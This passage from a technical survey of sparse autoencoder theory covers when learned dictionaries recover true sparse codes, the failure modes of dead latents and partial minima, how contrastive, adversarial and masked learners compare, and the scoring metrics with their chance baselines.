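| Rangamani and colleagues | Below about 1/k² | Below √m | Infinite |
| Nguyen and colleagues, signed codes | Small constant over log d | Up to d/log d | Infinite |
| Nguyen and colleagues, non-negative codes | Small constant over log d | Up to order 1/r² | Infinite |
| Chen and colleagues | Any; random weights | Constant | Finite; at least m |

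Chen and colleagues compared their full method, Group Bias Adaptation, with TopK, using autoencoders with 16,384 latents. The data were 100,000 points made from 4,096 atoms in 128 dimensions, with three atoms active at a time. Group Bias Adaptation recovered nearly all the atoms, about as many as TopK. They emphasise that it found the right number of active atoms without being given that number. However, they had set the five target activation frequencies between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent, and each atom was active on about 0.07 per cent of points. These targets act as ceilings, which alone limit the average to about seven active latents per point.

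Using several groups helped more when some atoms appeared less often than others. In a test where half the dictionary's atoms were rarer than the other half, recovery with a single group fell significantly once the rare atoms were less than 0.3 times as frequent as the common ones. With several groups, the autoencoder still learned many of the rare atoms at a frequency ratio below 0.1. Using several groups made no clear difference when the two halves differed in coefficient size instead.

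On activations from the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the method matched TopK's trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, and its latents were more consistent between training runs. Training with an L1 penalty gave even more consistent latents in three of four comparisons, but with worse reconstruction.

### When the lowest loss gives the wrong codes

Even an optimiser that always finds the lowest loss may not recover the true codes. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* argues that full recovery generally fails unless the features are extremely sparse. Its analysis covers autoencoders whose decoder is the transpose of the encoder, with no bias and no sparsity penalty.

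The paper starts with atoms arranged in opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the toy models of superposition, and concludes that W = Aᵀ minimises the reconstruction loss for them. The encoder then returns ReLU(AᵀAz), a version of the code z distorted by interference between atoms. For example, with the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and the code (0.5, 1.0, 0.8), the data point is (0.5, 0.2) and the encoder returns (0.5, 0.2, 0). The reconstruction is perfect, but the second atom, which was the most active, now ranks below the first, and the third is inactive.

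If the features become so sparse that two are almost never active together, this interference disappears. The paper proves that W = Aᵀ then minimises the loss and recovers the codes, provided no two atoms have a positive overlap. It also claims that this solution is unique, up to the order of the latents, when there are as many latents as atoms.

The conclusion is plausible, but the argument has several weaknesses. In the example, the second and third atoms cancel, so (0.5, 0.2, 0) and (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) produce the same data point. The failure is not specific to autoencoders, because no decoder could recover which one produced it. For three atoms at 120 degrees, W = Aᵀ is also not quite optimal. The reconstruction is too small whenever two latents are active together, and slightly larger weights would lower the average loss.

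The uniqueness claim also needs a limit on the number of active latents. Suppose the atoms are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and four latents match them. If all four latents are rotated by 30 degrees, they can still reconstruct every point in the plane perfectly, but none of them matches an atom. A TopK encoder with k = 1 would rule this out, because the rotated latents can only reconstruct an atom when two of them are active.

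At most 2d directions in d dimensions can avoid positive overlaps with each other, so the sparse theorem covers only mild superposition. The paper's experiment exceeds this limit, with 200 features in 20 dimensions, where the limit is 40. Its result is still consistent with the theory, since fewer features activated each latent as the features became sparser.

For less sparse features, the paper proposes changing the loss. If r is the error in the code, z − ẑ, then an autoencoder with the true dictionary has the reconstruction loss

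‖Ar‖² = ‖r‖² + rᵀ(AᵀA − I)r.

The first term is the error that matters for recovery, and the second comes from the overlaps between atoms. In the example, r is (0, 0.8, 0.8), so the first term is 1.28. The second is −1.28, so the two terms sum to zero even though the error is still there.

The remedy is to weight the reconstruction error in each data dimension, giving less weight to dimensions that mix more features. The amount of mixing is unknown in real data, so the paper uses each dimension's variance as a rough substitute and gives higher-variance dimensions more weight. In the synthetic experiment, the weighting reduced the error in the codes when features were relatively dense, without making reconstruction much worse. On the language model Pythia-160M, it raised an automated interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points across 12 layers. The score measures how well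 a language model, given a short description of a latent, can predict when that latent fires.

Reweighting can't fix the example above, because the reconstruction error is zero in every dimension. It should also make little difference for dictionaries of random atoms, where every dimension mixes all the features about equally.

### Where training gets stuck

Training can also stop at a point where the loss is higher than it needs to be. Tang and colleagues analysed such points for very sparse data, where the loss is approximately a weighted sum of the errors on single atoms:

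Σ Mᵢ‖aᵢ − Dσ(Waᵢ)‖².

The weight Mᵢ depends on how often and how strongly atom i appears alone. Within a region where each atom keeps activating the same latents, this loss is convex in D when W is fixed and in W when D is fixed. Tang and colleagues call this structure piecewise biconvex. A partial minimum is a point where changing either matrix alone, within that region, can't lower the loss.

Their smallest example has two orthogonal atoms, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two latents. The encoder applies ReLU and keeps the larger output. Both weights Mᵢ are 1, and the matrices are

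W = [1 1; 0 0], D = [½ 0; ½ 0],

where a semicolon separates rows. Latent 1 outputs 1 for either atom and latent 2 never fires. Both atoms therefore get the reconstruction (½, ½), with a squared error of ½ each and a total loss of 1. The correct solution, with one latent per atom, has a loss of 0.

Gradient descent can't leave this point. Moving latent 1 towards one atom increases the error on the other by at least as much as it reduces the error on the first, and latent 2 receives no gradient. Small random changes to latent 2 don't reduce the error, because latent 1 still has the larger output. With plain ReLU they would, because latent 2 could begin to respond to one atom and correct part of its error, so the point would be a saddle, not a minimum.

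Tang and colleagues proved that partial minima like this are common. Suppose an encoder can divide the atoms among the latents so that each atom activates exactly one latent and at least one latent responds to several atoms. Then there is a partial minimum with the same activation pattern and a positive loss. Gradient descent changes both matrices at once, so a partial minimum doesn't always trap it, and the theorem doesn't show how often training gets stuck.

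Their remedy, feature anchoring, adds a penalty that holds some latents close to known atoms. They tested it on their benchmark of 1,000 atoms in 768 dimensions, using 16,000 latents, and measured recovery only for atoms without an anchor. An atom counted as recovered if its similarity to some encoder row was above 0.95.

| Encoder | Recovered | Recovered with anchors | Mean best similarity | Mean best similarity with anchors |
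|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0% | 0% | 0.205 | 0.246 |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0% | 0.237 | 0.333 |
| TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% | 0.983 | 0.986 |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 89.4% | 0.981 | 0.988 |

The choice of encoder made far more difference than the anchors. Random rows would reach a mean best similarity of about 0.15, so the ReLU autoencoder had learned very little. This data set easily passes the rule of thumb for decoding, so the data were probably not at fault. The results in the table could reflect either a weakness of ReLU or poor tuning of its sparsity penalty.

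Some apparent failures disappear with more training. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy network with enough dimensions to give every feature its own. After 1,500 training steps, the sparsest features still seemed to share dimensions, which looked like superposition. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension and the loss was close to zero. Sparse features take longer to learn because they appear in few batches, so their weights rarely receive a useful gradient.

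### Dead latents and large offsets

Latent 2 in the small example is dead, meaning it never fires. A dead latent gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so it can't recover unless other parameters change. A common fix is resampling, which resets dead latents to directions that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. Tang and colleagues tried resampling in an autoencoder with 131,072 latents on activations from Llama 3.1 8B, and reached a lower final loss than without it. They interpret this as an escape from partial minima, though having more working latents could lower the loss even without such an escape.

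Many latents are already dead before training begins. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the same setup left almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72 per cent on the protein model AlphaFold3. They traced the difference to dimensions whose values are large and nearly constant across inputs. If μ now stands for the mean of the data, the input to a latent with encoder row w is

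w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ).

The first part is the same for every input. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A weight of −0.01 on the large dimension contributes about −10, and normal variation in the other dimensions is too small to make the latent fire. With a weight of +0.01, the latent fires on every input.

Simon and colleagues measure the problem with γ, the length of the mean vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For random initial weights and 100,000 inputs, they estimate that a share Φ(−4.26/γ) of latents never receive a positive input, where Φ is the normal distribution function. For TopK, the share that never fire is about Φ(t − 4.26/γ), where t is the normal quantile that leaves k divided by the number of latents above it. With 8,192 latents and k = 64, these formulas give:

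| γ | Never receive a positive input | Never reach the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 10 | 34% | 98% |
| 30 | 44% | 99% |

Across 454 combinations of models and layers, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the first kind of death and 0.89 with the second.

A bias can in principle cancel any constant offset, but learning that bias can take a very long time. In synthetic tests with γ = 20, latents that had died only because TopK selected others recovered within about 200,000 steps, as the selected latents became less active. Latents with permanently negative inputs could recover only as the bias moved towards the mean. With γ of 30 or more, 75 to 90 per cent of latents were still dead after two million steps. An auxiliary loss for dead latents prevented some new deaths but didn't speed up learning of the bias.

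Setting the bias to the centre of the data before training avoids the problem. In a synthetic test with γ = 40, this raised the average best similarity between learned and true directions from 0.38 to 0.97. On the protein model ESM3, a centred autoencoder with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 latents captured 73. SynthSAEBench hardly tests this problem because its constant offset is tiny compared with its data points.

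Centring alone doesn't prevent dead latents when nearly all the variance lies in a few directions. In the genomic model Evo1, four of 4,096 principal components contained 99 per cent of the variance. Even after centring, 73 per cent of latents were dead at the start of training and about 58 per cent at the end. Rescaling the data so that all principal components had equal variance eliminated the dead latents.

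Keeping latents alive doesn't guarantee that they learn the right directions. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reports that a matching pursuit autoencoder had only two dead latents on SynthSAEBench but recovered the atoms less well than a competing method.

### Which assumptions can be checked

For real activations, researchers can check the conditions that depend only on the data and the trained autoencoder, but not those that involve the true atoms.

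| Condition | Check on real activations |
|---|---|
| No large constant offset | Compute γ on a sample |
| Variance spread over many directions | Compute the principal components; Simon and colleagues recommend more than centring if the effective rank is below about 2% of the dimensions |
| Few dead latents | Count the latents that never fire on a large sample |
| Enough training | Train longer and see whether the latents still change |
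| Little dependence on the starting weights | Compare runs with different random seeds |
| Small overlaps between true atoms | None |
| Rare co-occurrence and similar frequencies | None |
| Few active atoms, and at least as many latents as atoms | None |
| Starting weights close to the true dictionary | None |

The learned dictionary may not show whether the true one meets the conditions. Nelson and colleagues point out that it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries that allow unique codes. Even if the learned directions have small overlaps, they may be the wrong directions, like the four rotated latents in the plane. Similarly, the firing rates of latents match those of the atoms only if the autoencoder has found the right features.

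With synthetic data, researchers can check every condition in the table. They can also start one training run at the true dictionary. If that run stays there and ends with a lower loss than runs from random weights, the optimiser failed to find the better solution in the random runs. If it moves away while the loss falls, a different dictionary has a lower loss, and neither longer training nor a better starting point will make training recover the true one.

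## What contrastive, adversarial and other learners recover from the same data

A sparse autoencoder learns from reconstruction error. Other learners predict labels, compare two altered copies of a data point, or predict hidden parts of a data point from visible ones. In analyses of several of these learners on sparse coding data, the neurons often come to point along the atoms too, but they can also learn noise or mixtures of atoms. The training objective largely determines which of these they learn.

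### Labels leave a small mixture in every neuron

*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) studies a two-layer ReLU network that learns to classify sparse coding data. The data have as many atoms as dimensions, and the atoms are orthogonal. About k atoms are active at a time, with positive or negative coefficients whose magnitudes are between 1/√k and 1. The label is the sign of Σ cⱼzⱼ, where zⱼ is the coefficient of atom j and the constants cⱼ all have similar magnitudes, so every atom matters about equally.

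Training starts from random weights. With slightly more neurons than atoms, each atom has at least one neuron that by chance points towards it slightly more than usual, and less strongly towards every other atom. This initial alignment grows during training until the neuron points mainly along its atom. The theorem by Chen and colleagues for sparse autoencoders relies on a similar chance alignment but needs far more latents.

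The neurons don't become pure atoms, however. Leaving out constants, a typical successful neuron ends up as

wᵢ ≈ aⱼ + (k/d) Σ cₗaₗ,

where the sum runs over all the other atoms. Allen-Zhu and Li call this second part a dense mixture. It builds up because gradient descent moves each neuron in directions that correlate with the label, and Σ cₗaₗ is such a direction. Overlap between atoms can't be the cause, since there is none. More data doesn't help either, and the mixture would appear even if training started from the exact atoms.

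An example with all constants set to 1 shows why the mixture is harmless on ordinary data but not under attack. The example has 10,000 dimensions and 25 active atoms with coefficients of ±0.2. The mixture contains 0.0025 of each atom. Because the coefficients have random signs, it adds only about 0.0025 to a neuron's input, compared with 0.2 from the neuron's own atom.

Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation of length 0.2 along the mixture. This changes each atom's coefficient by only 0.002, but the 10,000 small contributions add up to 0.05 in every neuron. With one neuron per atom, the 25 active neurons shift the classifier's output by 1.25. A typical output is about 1, so this is enough to reverse the prediction. If the neurons were pure atoms, the output would shift by only 0.05.

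Adversarial training searches for such perturbations at every step and trains the network on the perturbed inputs. These inputs correlate strongly with the mixture, so removing the mixture now lowers the training loss. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that if adversarial training starts from the ordinarily trained network, the error rate becomes small even under the worst perturbation of length just below 1/√k. The weights change very little overall.

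They saw a similar pattern in ResNet-34, an image classifier. Adversarial training raised its accuracy under attack from zero to more than 42 per cent, and most neurons kept roughly the same direction. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from over 80 per cent to over 65 per cent.

The theorem doesn't show that the network recovers the exact dictionary. It allows for weak attacks, which a network can withstand while keeping part of the mixture. Under a strong attack, the mixture must stop affecting the output, but the weights may still differ somewhat from the atoms.

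### Robust training can also remove atoms

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) later studied adversarial training when features overlap, using the toy model by Elhage and colleagues with 100 features in 20 dimensions. That network receives the sparse code itself as input and learns its own dictionary, so the question is which features it keeps and how it arranges them.

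Adversarial training made the network represent fewer features per dimension. In the networks Gorton and Lewis compared, average interference was about twice as high without it. They also varied the sparsity of the features and found that networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, although the arrangement in opposite pairs was an exception and was less vulnerable. They suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Allen-Zhu and Li's result shows that it can't be the only cause, because their networks are vulnerable even with orthogonal atoms.

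The evidence from real networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained ResNet18 models better at the same sparsity. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition, but reconstruction error doesn't directly measure the number of features or their overlap.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tested which features a network drops under adversarial training. In this test, 30 of the 100 features were strong, with an amplitude of 6, and 70 were weak, with an amplitude of 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. The ordinary network kept all 100 features at the two highest sparsity levels.

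This result is less surprising given the size of the attack. The attacker may perturb the input by 10 per cent of its average length, which is about 1 at the two highest sparsity levels. An active weak feature has a value of about 0.19, so the attacker can easily hide or imitate any weak feature. Still, the experiment shows that a more robust representation can be less complete.

Adversarial training doesn't always reduce the number of features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested several image networks, from single-layer ones to ResNet-18, and found that the effect shifted from fewer features towards more as capacity increased.

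### Contrastive learning needs the noise to differ between views

Contrastive learning makes two altered copies, or views, of each data point. It trains a network to produce similar outputs for the two views and dissimilar outputs for different data points. Wen and Li (2021) analysed this method for a one-layer ReLU network in *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*.

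The atoms are orthogonal, and there are far fewer atoms than dimensions. Coefficients are −1, 0 or 1, and only a few are non-zero at a time. The noise is much larger than the signal. With 1,000 atoms in a million dimensions and constants of 1, the noise has a length of about 51 and the signal about 1.4. But the noise is spread over so many dimensions that its standard deviation along any one atom is only about 0.05, so a neuron that pointed along the right atom could easily detect that atom.

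If the two views are identical, the network learns the noise instead. The noise is large and unique to each data point, so it distinguishes data points better than the atoms, which many data points share. Wen and Li proved that the network's output for a full data point then has almost the same direction as its output for the noise alone. A linear readout of these outputs can't usefully predict labels that depend on the code, however many labelled examples it is trained on.

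Random masking solves the problem. The first view keeps a random half of the coordinates, the second keeps the other half, and both double the values they keep. The noise in one half contains no information about the noise in the other, but an atom spread evenly over the coordinates remains visible in both. In the example, the atom's inner product with its masked and doubled copy is 1 ± 0.001.

The covariance matrix shows what the mask removes. If C is the covariance of the data, which has mean zero here, and x⁺ and x⁺⁺ are the two views, then

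E[x⁺(x⁺⁺)ᵀ] = C − diag(C).

The diagonal contains each coordinate's own variance, which is mostly noise. The rest contains the correlations between coordinates, which come only from the atoms.

Early in training, the bias is zero and the neurons respond linearly. With masks, their weights grow along the atoms but hardly at all in other directions. Without masks, they also grow at a comparable rate along the noise directions, which far outnumber the atoms.

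At this stage, the network has found only the subspace that the atoms span. Individual atoms emerge later, when the biases rise and each neuron begins to respond to the few atoms it happened to favour at the start. For slightly more neurons than atoms, Wen and Li proved that:

- Each neuron consists mainly of a small, bounded number of atoms.
- Every atom has at least one neuron that consists mainly of that atom alone.
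- The noise contributes a negligible share of each neuron's weights.

The true dictionary is therefore present among the neurons, but other neurons may mix several atoms, and someone without the ground truth might not know which neurons match single atoms. The support is also recoverable, because a neuron devoted to one atom responds when that atom is active and noise barely affects it.

In the proof, Wen and Li raise the biases by hand. They report that in synthetic experiments, trained biases also rise with masking and fall without it. The proof also requires atoms to be spread over many coordinates. If an atom had only one non-zero coordinate, the mask would always hide it from one of the two views, so the network couldn't distinguish it from noise.

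Image alterations have to disrupt whatever the network should ignore. Wen and Li found that random cropping alone left many neurons responding to mixtures of colours. Adding colour distortion removed some of these mixtures and made the neurons fire more sparsely.

### Learning without contrasting data points

Some methods train a network to match its representations of the two views without pushing those of other data points apart. The network can do this by computing the same feature in every neuron. In practice, adding a small trainable layer called a prediction head to one of the two branches usually prevents this.

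*The Mechanism of Prediction Head in Non-contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (Wen and Li, 2022) explains the prediction head's role using a simpler data model than full sparse coding. Each data point contains one of two orthogonal features, one much stronger than the other. The feature appears in several patches, and the rest contain noise. Each view of a data point keeps a different random half of its patches.

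Without the head, every neuron learns the strong feature unless there are very many neurons. With two neurons and a trained head, each learns a different feature. Without the head, the network still reaches the lowest possible loss, so the loss alone can't explain why the head helps. The explanation lies in the order of training:

1. One neuron learns the strong feature first.
2. The head adds this neuron's output to the other neuron's prediction, which reduces the second neuron's need to learn the same feature.
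3. The second neuron's gradient then favours the weak feature. This step depends on normalised outputs and on blocking the gradient through one of the two views.
4. Once both neurons have learned their features, the head returns to passing each output through unchanged.

On three image data sets, the connections between neurons in the head also grew early in training and then shrank.

### Predicting hidden coordinates

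Masking also helps a learner that reconstructs its input. In *Hiding Data Helps*, Chidambaram, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied noisy sparse coding data with a learned dictionary larger than the true one. They proved that with enough extra atoms, a wrong dictionary can have a lower reconstruction loss than the true one, even with infinite data and perfect optimisation.

The wrong dictionary can fit the data better than the true one because its atoms can blend true atoms. If each learned atom combines two true atoms, then k learned atoms can combine 2k true ones. Each sample contains only k active true atoms, so the learner uses the extra freedom to fit the noise. The construction needs a huge dictionary, on the order of m²d atoms, but in experiments a dictionary of twice the true size was enough to cause the problem.

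Their remedy is to infer the code from some coordinates and measure the reconstruction error on the others. Fitting the noise in the visible coordinates doesn't help predict independent noise in the hidden ones. They proved that as the signal becomes stronger, this masked loss approaches its lowest possible value at the true dictionary. This holds for any number of atoms, provided their overlaps on the visible coordinates are small enough for orthogonal matching pursuit. The result doesn't rule out other dictionaries that do equally well.

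Chidambaram and colleagues tested this with 200 atoms in 100 dimensions, five active at a time, and noise about as large as the signal. With masking, the learner inferred the codes from 90 coordinates at each step and tried to predict the other ten. Some runs started from the true dictionary plus extra atoms. Training with ordinary reconstruction moved the learned atoms away from the true ones, and further as the dictionary grew, while the error with masking stayed nearly constant. When the noise was ten times smaller, both methods recovered the atoms almost perfectly. SynthSAEBench contains no noise, so it can't reveal this failure.

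*The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling* (Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová, 2026) isolated the effect of masking in a simpler model. Each data point contains a multiple of one shared direction, plus noise that is stronger in some coordinates than in others. The model allows an exact comparison, though its data aren't a sparse code. An ordinary linear autoencoder with one hidden unit finds the direction of greatest variance, which may be the noisiest coordinate. A masked one favours correlations between coordinates, because masking again removes the diagonal of the covariance matrix.

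They proved that the masked autoencoder can find a direction partly aligned with the true one from a number of samples proportional to the dimension. Under certain conditions on the noise, ordinary reconstruction fails at every such sample size. If the noise is equally strong in every coordinate, their calculations predict no advantage from masking in the linear model, because the diagonal is then nearly constant and removing it doesn't change the leading direction.

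Medina Moreira and colleagues also found that drawing new masks for the same data point reduces the number of data points needed. On images, random cropping and flipping had obscured this benefit, because they also change what each mask hides. Without cropping and flipping, new masks gave better accuracy than fixed ones on two image data sets.

### Denoising and joint embedding

A denoiser learns to recover a clean data point from a noisy copy. *Unconditional CNN denoisers contain sparse semantic representation of images* (2025) explains that the best possible denoiser returns the average clean data point given the noisy one. For sparse coding data x = Az, this average is A E[z | noisy x]. The average depends only on the distribution of the data, so denoising can't distinguish two dictionaries that produce the same distribution. A good denoiser also doesn't have to contain a separate neuron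 for each atom.

A learner can build the dictionary into the denoiser. *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models* (2026) describes a method that infers the most probable code from the noisy image, then updates the dictionary to reduce a weighted reconstruction error. Unlike classical sparse coding, this method does not assume that the atoms' activities are independent, an assumption that is otherwise hard to relax.

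Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) predict the network's representation of one part of the data from its representation of another. *Social-JEPA* (2026) points out that when the prediction is perfect, any invertible linear map of the representation gives another perfect solution. If the true code z is a perfect solution, so is Bz for any invertible matrix B, even when every entry of Bz mixes all the atoms. The objective therefore can't identify individual atoms without another constraint.

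*Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) introduces a JEPA whose outputs have to match a distribution with many exact zeros. This constraint should exclude most linear mixtures, since mixing sparse codes usually makes them dense. But a sparse representation isn't necessarily the true code, so it would be useful to test the method on data with known atoms.

Contrastive learners can also use non-negative outputs. *Beyond Matryoshka* (2025) cites a 2024 theorem that a non-negative contrastive objective has a unique solution under mild conditions. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) links this objective to non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a matrix by a product of two non-negative ones. It also reports that non-negativity alone doesn't produce a satisfactory dictionary, and that the dictionary needs to be large enough.

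*Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* (2025) proves a related result on different data. The label depends on a few positions in a long input, and after one gradient step, each of two attention heads aligns with one of the relevant positions. Those positions are the same for every input, whereas in sparse coding the support changes from one data point to the next.

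### How the learners compare

Wen and Li's contrastive result holds even when the noise is far larger than the signal, but none of the proofs in the table below covers a dictionary as crowded as SynthSAEBench's. Wen and Li assume orthogonal atoms, as do Allen-Zhu and Li, who state that their results extend to atoms with small overlaps. Chidambaram and colleagues allow more atoms than dimensions, but their limit on overlaps is about as strict as the coherence test for unique codes.

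| Objective | What the learner recovers | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Predict labels | Atoms, each with a small mixture of the others | Orthogonal atoms; all matter about equally for the label |
| Predict labels under attack | The same atoms, with the mixture made harmless | Training starts from the ordinary classifier; strong attack |
| Contrast data points, identical views | Mostly noise | Strong, dense noise |
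| Contrast data points, masked views | Dictionary and support, though some neurons may mix atoms | Orthogonal, spread-out atoms; independent noise; biases raised by hand |
| Match masked views without contrast | Both features with a trained head; otherwise only the stronger | Two orthogonal features, one per data point |
| Predict hidden coordinates from a sparse code | The true dictionary is nearly optimal, but perhaps not the only one | Very strong signal; small overlaps; known k |
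| Predict hidden coordinates with one linear unit | Partial alignment with one direction | Enough samples; advantage over ordinary reconstruction requires uneven noise |
| Predict one representation from another | At best the code up to an invertible linear map | Perfect prediction; no sparsity constraint |

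## Scoring recovery

The dictionary, the support and the coefficient values need separate scores, because a learner can get one right and the others wrong. Explained variance, the usual measure of reconstruction, doesn't test any of the three.

### Explained variance

Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the total variance of the data:

1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean.

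A wrong dictionary can score better on reconstruction than the true one. In toy experiments, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) compared trained SAEs with an SAE built from the true atoms. When fewer latents could fire than there were active atoms, the trained SAEs reconstructed the data much better, even though their latents mixed several atoms. Mixing helps in this case because one latent can cover several active atoms at once.

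Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a similar mismatch when they trained five SAE designs on SynthSAEBench. Matching pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but scored poorly at recovering the true feature directions and detecting when features fire. Matryoshka SAEs, which train each nested group of latents to reconstruct the data by itself, scored best on both measures despite poor reconstruction.

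### Scoring the directions

The simplest score for the dictionary finds the latent nearest to each atom. If dⱼ is the decoder column of latent j, scaled to unit length, atom i gets the score

sᵢ = maxⱼ ⟨aᵢ, dⱼ⟩.

Researchers either average this over the atoms or count the atoms above a threshold. The threshold is 0.8 in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and 0.9 in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), so the two papers' recovery rates aren't directly comparable.

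The weakness of this score is that one latent can count for several atoms. Take three atoms in three dimensions:

a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), a₃ = (0, 0, 1)

Suppose an SAE has learned one latent halfway between a₁ and a₂ and two copies of a₃. The similarities are:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| a₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every atom has a latent with similarity above 0.8, so the recovery rate is 100 per cent, and the average similarity is 0.93. But the SAE has only two different directions for three atoms.

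The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) avoids this by using each latent at most once. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, and with L latents and m atoms the score is

MCC = (1/min(L, m)) Σ |⟨aᵢ, dⱼ⟩|,

where the sum runs over the matched pairs. In the example, latent 1 can match only one of the first two atoms, and the other has to take a copy of a₃, with similarity 0. The MCC is (0.89 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.63.

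MCC can overstate recovery in two ways. Because it divides by the smaller of L and m, an SAE with fewer latents than atoms isn't penalized for the atoms it leaves out. On SynthSAEBench, an SAE with 4,096 perfect latents would score 1 despite missing 12,288 atoms. MCC also takes absolute values, so a latent that points in exactly the opposite direction to its atom gets full credit. That makes sense for signed codes, but a latent with non-negative output can't represent a positive coefficient using a reversed direction.

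Uniqueness measures duplication directly. To compute it, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso find the atom nearest to each latent, count the different atoms, and divide by the number of latents. The example has a uniqueness of 2/3.

### Scoring the codes

Researchers can also compute an MCC on the codes. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) defines it as the average correlation between true and learned components under the best one-to-one pairing. For SAEs, the correlation is between each atom's coefficient and a latent's output across many data points. This MCC tests the values only up to scale and offset, so a latent that always returned half the true coefficient would still score 1.

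This version can also mislead when coefficients are correlated. Suppose two latents return 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ have equal variance. The score is 0.89 if z₁ and z₂ are uncorrelated and 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9, although the latents mix the two coefficients by the same amount in both cases. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) proved that the score of such an encoder approaches 1 as the correlation does.

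For the support, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat each latent as a detector of its nearest atom:

- Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the atom is active.
- Recall is the share of the atom's active points on which the latent fires.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall), which is high only if both are.

They average F1 over latents, so an atom that isn't matched to any latent doesn't lower the mean. Suppose each atom in the example is active independently on 10 per cent of points. Latent 1 fires whenever a₁ or a₂ is active, and the other two latents fire whenever a₃ is. Latent 1 then has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.1/0.19 = 0.53 and an F1 of 0.69. The other two latents each have an F1 of 1, so the mean F1 is 0.90.

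L0 and the number of dead latents are quick checks on the support. L0 should be close to the number of active atoms that the SAE has latents for, which is about 25 of 34 on SynthSAEBench with 4,096 latents. A large mismatch means the codes are wrong even when reconstruction is good. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* reports 200 training runs on data with 256 atoms. Reconstruction error was close to its minimum, but fewer than 4 per cent of atoms had a latent above 0.9, and the codes were about ten times denser than the true ones.

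A latent can also fail to fire when its atom is present, even if its decoder column closely matches that atom. In a toy experiment by Shi and colleagues, 22 atoms each had a decoder column with similarity above 0.9. Two of the matched latents in a well-trained dictionary never fired when their atom was present, compared with up to 17 in a degraded one.

Shuffling the decoder columns among the latents ruins the reconstruction but leaves the MCC on directions unchanged, because the same directions are still there. F1 falls if the study pairs latents with atoms by decoder direction, but not if it pairs them by when they fire. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter matching rule to compare two SAEs. It matches encoder rows and decoder columns separately, and counts a feature as shared only if both matchings agree and both similarities pass a threshold.

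### Scores that chance alone produces

A random dictionary still scores above zero. In 100 dimensions, the similarity between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 1/√100 = 0.1. With 3,200 random latents, an atom's similarity to its nearest latent is the largest of 3,200 such draws. The largest of 3,200 standard normal draws is typically about 3.5, so this similarity is about 3.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. The common approximation √(2 ln L/d), for L latents in d dimensions, gives 0.40, which is slightly too high at this size.

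*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* cites a bound of exp(−dτ²/2) on the probability that a random direction has a similarity of at least τ with a given one. For τ = 0.8 and d = 100, the bound is about 10⁻¹⁴, so even with ten million pairs of atoms and latents, a match above 0.8 is almost certainly not due to chance.

Similar calculations give the chance levels of the other scores:

| Score | Setting | Chance level |
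|---|---|---|
| Nearest-latent similarity | 3,200 latents, 100 dimensions | 0.35 |
| MCC on directions | 4,096 latents, 16,384 atoms, 768 dimensions | 0.15 |
| Uniqueness | Same | 0.88 |
| F1 | Atom and unrelated latent each active on 1% of points | 0.01 |
| F1 | Atom active on 40% of points, latent that always fires | 0.57 |

Uniqueness is so high because random latents rarely match the same atom when there are four times as many atoms as latents. High uniqueness therefore means little unless the MCC is also high. The last row shows that F1 can overstate how well latents recover very frequent atoms, which is a reason to report F1 separately for common and rare atoms.

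The chance level for the MCC on codes depends mainly on the number of data points. Joshi and colleagues show that it scales roughly as √(2 ln L/n) for L latents and n points, because the score uses the best of L accidental correlations for each atom. With 4,096 latents and 10,000 points, this gives 0.04.

They advise against trusting the score when the number of latents exceeds a tenth of the number of points. This ratio is probably a poor guide for large dictionaries, since L enters their formula only through its logarithm. But the formula can also underestimate the score for pure noise. With half as many latents as points, they measured 0.83, while the formula never exceeds 0.61.

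Sparse codes make chance correlations larger still. An atom active on 0.05 per cent of points appears about five times in 10,000. Among 4,096 unrelated latents that fire equally rarely, about ten will fire on one of those five points, and each will have a correlation of about 0.2 with the atom. The safest baseline is the score of a random encoder of the same size on the same data, which Joshi and colleagues also recommend.

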